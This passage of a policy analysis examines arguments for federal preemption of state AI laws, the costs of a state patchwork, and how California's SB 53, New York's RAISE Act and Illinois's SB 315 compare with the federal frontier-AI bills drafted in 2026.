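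Castro also argues that existing law covers many harms. Discrimination is illegal, he writes, whether a company uses "AI, Excel, or a dartboard." He is largely right about the prohibition, but a rejected applicant who does not know that software made the decision has little chance of challenging it. An Illinois law addresses this by requiring employers to disclose their use of AI in employment decisions. Castro acknowledges gaps in existing law by praising the Take It Down Act, the 2025 federal law against sharing intimate deepfakes. He wants Congress to fill such gaps one at a time.

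Castro's remaining argument is that advocates of regulation have "zero incentive" to compromise in Congress while they can turn to the most sympathetic state legislature. Preemption, he argues, would force all sides to negotiate. Congress might preempt state laws and then do nothing, but Castro replies that preemption means one set of federal rules, not an absence of rules, and that existing laws would apply in the meantime.

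But the House moratorium contained no such set of rules. It would have freed companies from most AI-specific state laws for ten years whether or not Congress acted, so they would have had little reason to negotiate. Castro considers only the incentives of the people who want regulation. After the moratorium failed, Bullock expected any new attempt would have to offer substantive federal policy to win Democratic votes, which suggests that the threat of state laws was pushing opponents of regulation to negotiate.

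State pressure doesn't guarantee federal action either. States have passed privacy laws for years, yet disagreement over preemption has repeatedly blocked federal privacy bills, as *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?* (Kohler 2025) recounts. Congress also sometimes has good reason to displace state rules without replacing them. In 1978 it barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services because it wanted competition to set them. That law left state rules on lost luggage, airport zoning and much else in place, whereas the AI moratorium had no comparable limit.

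### What a patchwork costs

Castro's case depends most on the claim that differing state laws are expensive. In May he cited more than 450 AI-related bills in 2023 and more than 550 by March 2025. These figures are weak evidence of cost, because most bills fail and many of those that pass do not regulate companies.

States considered 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 136, according to Hayden (2026) in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies. Only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies, about one for every 44 bills. Hayden found that states enacted 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 33 laws in 12 states put specific duties on developers or deployers (the organizations that use AI systems), and another 43 were budget measures, including money for AI research at the University of North Carolina.

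Hayden's figure of 33 depends on a narrow definition. The same report counts 69 consumer protection laws, at least 36 of which fall outside the 33, though some of those may still affect businesses. The number of laws is also growing. States were considering more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that fourteen states, eight of them under full Republican control, had enacted companion-chatbot or similar laws that year.

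Hayden sees an emerging consensus in state legislation, but laws with the same aim can still differ in ways that are expensive for companies. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents startups, notes that Georgia's chatbot law covers chatbots embedded in other platforms, which earlier proposals did not. A small company would need a lawyer to discover that. Castro's concern is therefore reasonable, but supporting it requires a measure of those costs, which a count of bills does not provide.

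ITIF does have an estimate for privacy laws. ITIF's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022) put the out-of-state cost of 50 such laws at $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over a decade. "Out-of-state" means what one state's law costs businesses in the others. ITIF reached the figure in four steps:

1. It scored each state's privacy restrictions from 2003 to 2021, adding other states' restrictions in proportion to those states' share of data-heavy industries.
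2. It multiplied the scores by a measure of how much each industry relies on data, based on software spending per worker.
3. It compared the results with industry profits and found that one more unit of restriction went with 0.39 percent lower profits.
4. It projected this onto a scenario in which all 50 states pass privacy laws within 15 years.

ITIF counted ten new restrictions for California. Ten times 0.39 percent of the state's $1.19 trillion in business profits is about $46 billion a year.

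The result is a correlation, and ITIF calls it a rough projection. The model adjusts for the size of each state's economy, national trends and differences between industries, but not for other lasting differences between states. If profits were lower in states with strict privacy laws for some unrelated reason, the estimated effect of those laws could include that difference.

ITIF also overstated what the figure means. Its press release *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) presents it as the extra cost compared with a single federal law. But a federal law would have costs too, and they would depend on how strict it was. In ITIF's scenario, three states adopt ten restrictions, eight adopt four and the other 39 adopt two, for a total cost of $239 billion a year. Scaled up to the whole country, ITIF's in-state costs imply that a federal law with ten restrictions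 would cost about $310 billion a year, more than the patchwork, and one with two restrictions about $62 billion. Much of the saving would therefore come from the law being lenient rather than from there being only one.

Neither of Castro's articles gives an equivalent figure for AI laws, though either would have been a natural place for one. Bullock judged in November 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect did not significantly burden developers or deployers. That is also an opinion, so the cost of the patchwork of state AI laws remains largely unmeasured.

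The privacy model does not show that small firms suffer most, either, because it assumes that their costs are proportional to their share of payroll. There is still good reason to expect a heavier burden on small firms, since a legal review costs much the same for a company of ten as for a company of ten thousand. Critics say preemption mainly benefits large companies, and Kohler notes that Meta, Google and OpenAI all backed the moratorium. Castro concedes that large companies would benefit, but says that startups and universities would too, and that large companies are best able to comply with 50 sets of rules. His reply is persuasive for laws on chatbots or hiring software, but not for a law like SB 1047, with its $100 million cost threshold.

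### Four laws under ITIF's line and the moratorium

In November, Castro explained ITIF's distinction between AI development and use by comparing AI to bicycles. He said states require cyclists to wear helmets but do not regulate how manufacturers design bicycles. States could regulate, for example, how schools and police use AI. The table applies this distinction, and then the House text, to two real laws and two hypothetical ones.

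| State law | Castro's November line | House moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013: developers must disclose information about their training data | Preempted, as development | Blocked |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act: duties for developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Developer duties preempted, deployer duties allowed | Blocked |
| Hypothetical: employers must audit hiring software for bias | Allowed, as use | Blocked |
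| Hypothetical: public schools may not let AI alone decide a grade | Allowed, as use | Probably allowed |

The California law is the easiest case because a developer trains a model once for the whole country, and the House text mentioned documentation requirements. Haykel thought the moratorium would likely have voided the law. The duty to disclose training data falls on development, even if, as California could argue, it does not dictate how anyone builds a model.

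Colorado's law straddles the line. As passed, it required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. Developers also had to publish information about risks, and deployers had to assess the impact of their systems and disclose that they were using them. Castro objected that such rules would push developers to over-correct and censor anything controversial. Governor Jared Polis, who had asked legislators to rework the law, backed the moratorium. Legislators failed to agree on a revision in a 2025 special session and postponed enforcement to June 30, 2026.

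Castro's distinction would keep the part of the law that covers deployers. But an employer cannot properly assess software without information from the company that made it, so a state rule on use can put pressure on development even if it never mentions developers.

ITIF's principle and the moratorium differ most clearly on the hiring audit requirement. Castro's distinction permits the requirement because it regulates what an employer does within the state. The moratorium would have blocked it because the requirement applies only to automated tools and carries no criminal penalty. Haykel expected the moratorium to block two existing Illinois laws on AI in hiring as well.

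Castro might defend that outcome with another of his principles, that states should pass technology-neutral laws and not single out AI. Under this principle, a state could require audits of every selection method, including paper tests. But the principle conflicts with his analogy, since a helmet law for cyclists singles out bicycles. If states may pass only technology-neutral laws, they have much less power over the use of AI than his November line suggests.

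The school rule would probably have survived the moratorium. Haykel thought the moratorium was unlikely to apply to laws in California and New Hampshire on state agencies' own use of AI, because they do not appear to regulate interstate commerce. He was less sure about a Maine law that bars public agencies from contracting with outside companies for facial surveillance. A ban on schools buying a commercial grading product might have raised the same doubt.

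The House text was closer to Castro's May 2025 proposal that Congress preempt broad state requirements on both "the development and use of AI." By November he was defending a narrower principle, and the moratorium he had supported was inconsistent with it. A draft federal bill in June 2026 came closer to that principle. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

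## California's SB 53 and the federal proposals of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, less than three months after the Senate removed the moratorium, Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Its main proponent was Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047. SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, but ITIF still opposed it. By August 2026, New York and Illinois had similar laws. A bipartisan draft in Congress also included much of California's approach, and ITIF praised that draft.

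### What SB 53 requires

The law covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing a new model, they must tell the state about its intended uses and whether it will be open source, according to Omaar, in *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, published in October 2025. After a catastrophic safety incident they have 15 days to file a report, or 24 hours if it endangers lives. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties:

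- publish a safety framework and keep it up to date;
- assess catastrophic risks and send summaries to the California Office of Emergency Services;
- protect the weights of unreleased models;
- run an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and protect them from retaliation.

The attorney general can impose fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Omaar liked several of these provisions. She wrote that incident reporting lets regulators learn from real failures and that whistleblower channels are a simple way to hear about imminent risks. She also preferred published frameworks to the annual audits in SB 1047. She disliked both thresholds because the revenue test penalizes size instead of risk and the compute test misses smaller but capable models. She thought those flaws might not have outweighed the benefits in a federal law, but she rejected any state version because "state action on this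 topic creates fragmentation that harms innovation by definition."

The claim that state action is harmful by definition is too broad, because it would apply even if all fifty states passed identical laws, and no evidence could count against it. But Omaar also made two predictions that later events can test. The first was that other states would "imitate the idea but not clone the details," so their laws would diverge in scope, enforcement and definitions. The second was that SB 53 would make a federal compromise harder to reach, because Republicans such as Ted Cruz would treat California's law as the left-most position in the debate and resist it.

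### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The act originally covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing, as well as distilled models, which developers derive from larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, as Michelle Lopes Maldonado recounts in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition of a frontier model.

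The table compares the three laws with the Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026. It draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, comparisons by two Washington think tanks.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Disputed | 15 days |
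| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |
| Independent audits | Optional | Optional | Required | Required every six months, by licensed auditors |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but weaker |
| Ownership filings | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The two think tanks disagree about the Illinois deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum gives it as 72 hours and CSIS as 15 days.

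Omaar was right that the states would not copy every detail, but of her three kinds of divergence, only differences in enforcement have appeared. Scope and definitions have converged, and New York gave up its own definition to match California's. All three laws also set similar thresholds for catastrophic incidents, of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

The laws also do not conflict in the way she feared. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours, commissions the Illinois audit and files the ownership paperwork can comply with all three, using much the same safety framework. Her fear might still come true in Michigan, where H.B. 4668 would cover models that cost as little as $5 million in computing if the developer had spent $100 million on such models in the past year. In mid-2026, the bill was not close to passing.

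### What compliance has involved

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Omaar had warned that duplicative compliance would drain resources from innovation, but she gave no estimate. The clearest example from the law's first months suggests that a company can comply cheaply. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Elon Musk's xAI published a "barebones framework" that describes its precautions in cursory and general terms. The law gives California no realistic way to demand more.

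This is also evidence against SB 53's reliance on public and market pressure, which Omaar praised, because that pressure had not led xAI to provide as much detail as its competitors usually do.

One company's document doesn't show what the others spend, and complying with three laws takes more legal work than complying with one. Still, the heaviest duties fall only on companies with revenue above $500 million, which can afford the lawyers. Leaving California would not reduce their duties much, since New York and Illinois impose similar ones on companies based elsewhere.

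### The 10^26 threshold

Maldonado argues in an August 2026 article that the compute threshold shared by all these laws has little technical basis. The Biden administration first used it in 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although it was meant to cover a handful of systems.

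The training-compute threshold also misses some capable models, partly because training methods keep improving. A developer can also distill a large model into a small one that inherits much of its behavior. Newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, and a count of training operations leaves that out.

The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. Two hundred models could come from fewer than two hundred regulated companies, because one developer may release many models, and SB 53 reserves its strictest rules for the largest developers. A growing count is also not a defect in itself, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no safer when 199 others can do the same.

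Maldonado wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. She also wants the category to stay relatively small. These aims could conflict, because if dangerous capabilities become common, that definition will cover many models. ITIF would then have to choose between the two aims, and only the capability-based definition follows from its principle of regulating according to risk.

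The proposal is compatible with Omaar's criticism of SB 1047's clause about models of "similar general capability," because she objected to undefined terms and an expert agency could define them. The European Union offers a partial precedent. The Center for Data Innovation article notes that the EU presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations but lets developers rebut the presumption by showing that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

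### The White House and the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a task force to challenge them in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message*, Castro called the order "both prudent and justified" as long as Congress failed to act. He approved of its exceptions for child safety and state procurement, and of its plan to evaluate state laws on their merits.

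An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, and Castro acknowledged that executive action alone would not settle the matter. He valued the order mainly as pressure. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that the administration also pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah. But New York amended its frontier law instead of repealing it, and Illinois passed a stricter one. Some members of Congress objected to the threat to withhold money from states, and Maui Now reported on their bill, the GUARDRAILS Act, which would stop the order from taking effect.

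The White House published its recommendations for a federal law in March 2026. Castro, in *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy*, praised its case for preempting "burdensome" state laws while leaving generally applicable ones alone. He also liked that it favored parental controls over sweeping age verification and left courts to decide whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. But the framework was a short list of goals. Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released the first legislative text, a wide-ranging draft that also covered platform liability and intellectual property.

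None of this required much of frontier developers. Castro had said in November that preemption meant one set of federal rules. He now endorsed a light-touch framework that would preempt state AI laws, but he did not say what duties, if any, would replace those in SB 53.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and all covered developers to publish a transparency report with each new model. Its compute threshold and incident-reporting deadlines were similar to those in SB 53. Bullock writes that some of its transparency provisions are "lifted almost verbatim" from California's.

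The draft also went beyond California's law by giving federal officials power to set minimum standards for safety frameworks, so a company could not comply with a document as thin as xAI's. But its whistleblower section was weaker than California's, because it protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law. An employee who warned the government about a dangerous but legal project would have had no federal protection from retaliation.

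The draft is the best test of Omaar's second prediction. Obernolte had supported the moratorium, so he was the kind of Republican she expected to reject anything from Sacramento, but he used California's law as a template. He and Trahan wrote in a Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that many of the state efforts "reflect serious work."

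SB 53 probably didn't bring them together, though. Trahan attributed her support for the bill to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed Washington in April 2026. Congress had passed no compromise by December, so Omaar was right that one would be hard to reach, but other obstacles mattered more. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, and many supporters of AI regulation objected to how much state law the draft would override.

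For three years, the draft would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The clause shows how hard it is to apply Castro's line between development and use. Bullock expects courts to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. By the same reasoning, a state rule on how chatbots treat children might be preempted if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance.

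ITIF was more positive. Maldonado's *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance* called the proposal "one of the most serious federal attempts yet" at a national framework. She asked the sponsors to improve the independent reviews, let the compute threshold change over time and consider "state concerns" when setting the scope and duration of preemption. That last request was more conciliatory than anything in Castro's two articles on preemption.

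### Why ITIF praised licensed auditors

Maldonado also praised the draft's "independent auditing through licensed verifiers." Eight months earlier, Omaar had listed the lack of mandatory audits as one of SB 53's advantages over SB 1047, which would have required annual audits "against rigid safety mandates."

The federal audits would have been more demanding. Large developers would have needed one every six months, and the auditor would have judged both whether they had complied with the law and whether their precautions were adequate. Officials could have ordered more audits after an incident. The two bills were not very different in rigidity, because the final SB 1047 let developers write their own safety protocols and held them to a standard of reasonable care.

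Licensing is a better reason to prefer the federal version. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock explains that auditors will compete for their business by causing the least trouble, and that the law's requirement of "demonstrated competence" does little to stop this. A federal regulator could write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licenses of lenient auditors. SB 1047 also provided for state rules on audits, but California would have had far less staff and expertise to enforce them.

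A single federal audit would also spare companies separate audits in several states. This fits ITIF's general position, and Omaar had already said that provisions she rejected in a state law could be worthwhile in a federal one. The two positions are consistent in preferring federal action, but not in how they treat audits. If independent review makes frontier models safer, SB 1047's audits had a benefit to weigh against fragmentation, but Omaar described them only as a fault. A federal agency that licenses every auditor is also open to the criticism she made of a Virginia proposal, that routing oversight through a single authority turned accountability into "a paperwork exercise."

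The draft also left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. The government could have punished a developer for refusing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's findings. Maldonado asked for stronger reviews but did not specifically mention this gap.

### The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting comments and introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would preempt state requirements on developers in only three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk: public disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own agencies. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315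 as examples of the laws the preemption clause targets.

This is close to what Bullock had called a reasonable compromise, in which Congress replaces state catastrophic-risk laws with stronger federal ones and leaves other state laws in place. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause but endorsed the new bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. But the new clause had no expiration date, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it would permanently constrain states.

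The bill would give ITIF less preemption than Castro's line between development and use would. For example, California's law on disclosing training data regulates development, but it would probably survive because it is not about catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they are not in any of the three areas. California could also argue that duties already in force are exempt, because the bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations."

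The July bill changed two other things that ITIF had commented on. It would require licensed auditors only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers in the next tier down would need an annual audit from any competent third party, a standard much like the Illinois one. The bill would also let a federal official raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. That change would address Maldonado's complaint that the law would eventually cover too many models, but not her complaint that it misses small, capable ones.

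The bill would give the Commerce secretary a new emergency power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless renewed, and developers could challenge a final order in court. These provisions would address some of the concerns ITIF later raised about kill switches, because they specify who may give the order, on what grounds and for how long.

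The House did not vote on it. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In October, a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating leaked to the press. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law.

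### Two coalitions and three bills

On November 16, in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, Castro described two coalitions that could form in Congress. In one, progressive Democrats join populist Republicans who distrust large technology companies. He expects this group to favor moratoriums on data centers, pauses in AI development and expansive regulation of "everything from model safety to competition policy." In the other, pragmatic members of both parties support AI adoption, scientific research and help for workers moving into new jobs. Its safeguards would include making data centers pay their fair share of electricity costs and increasing federal funding for safety research.

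A pragmatic coalition could want strict rules for frontier models, and in 2026 one did. Obernolte and Trahan wrote the year's most prominent bipartisan safety bill and presented it as a way to protect both innovation and the public. Maldonado had praised their June draft for its audits and transparency rules. Castro is right that the debate should include how to spread AI's benefits, but he is wrong to place binding safety rules outside the pragmatic coalition.

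By early December the leading proposals had moved further from ITIF. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, set binding safety standards and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
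- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte was still discussing it with her but had not formally joined it.

As currently written, all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, so frontier developers could still face stricter rules in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's bill had included preemption in July, when Obernolte was its lead sponsor. She had less reason to keep it without him, and Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January.
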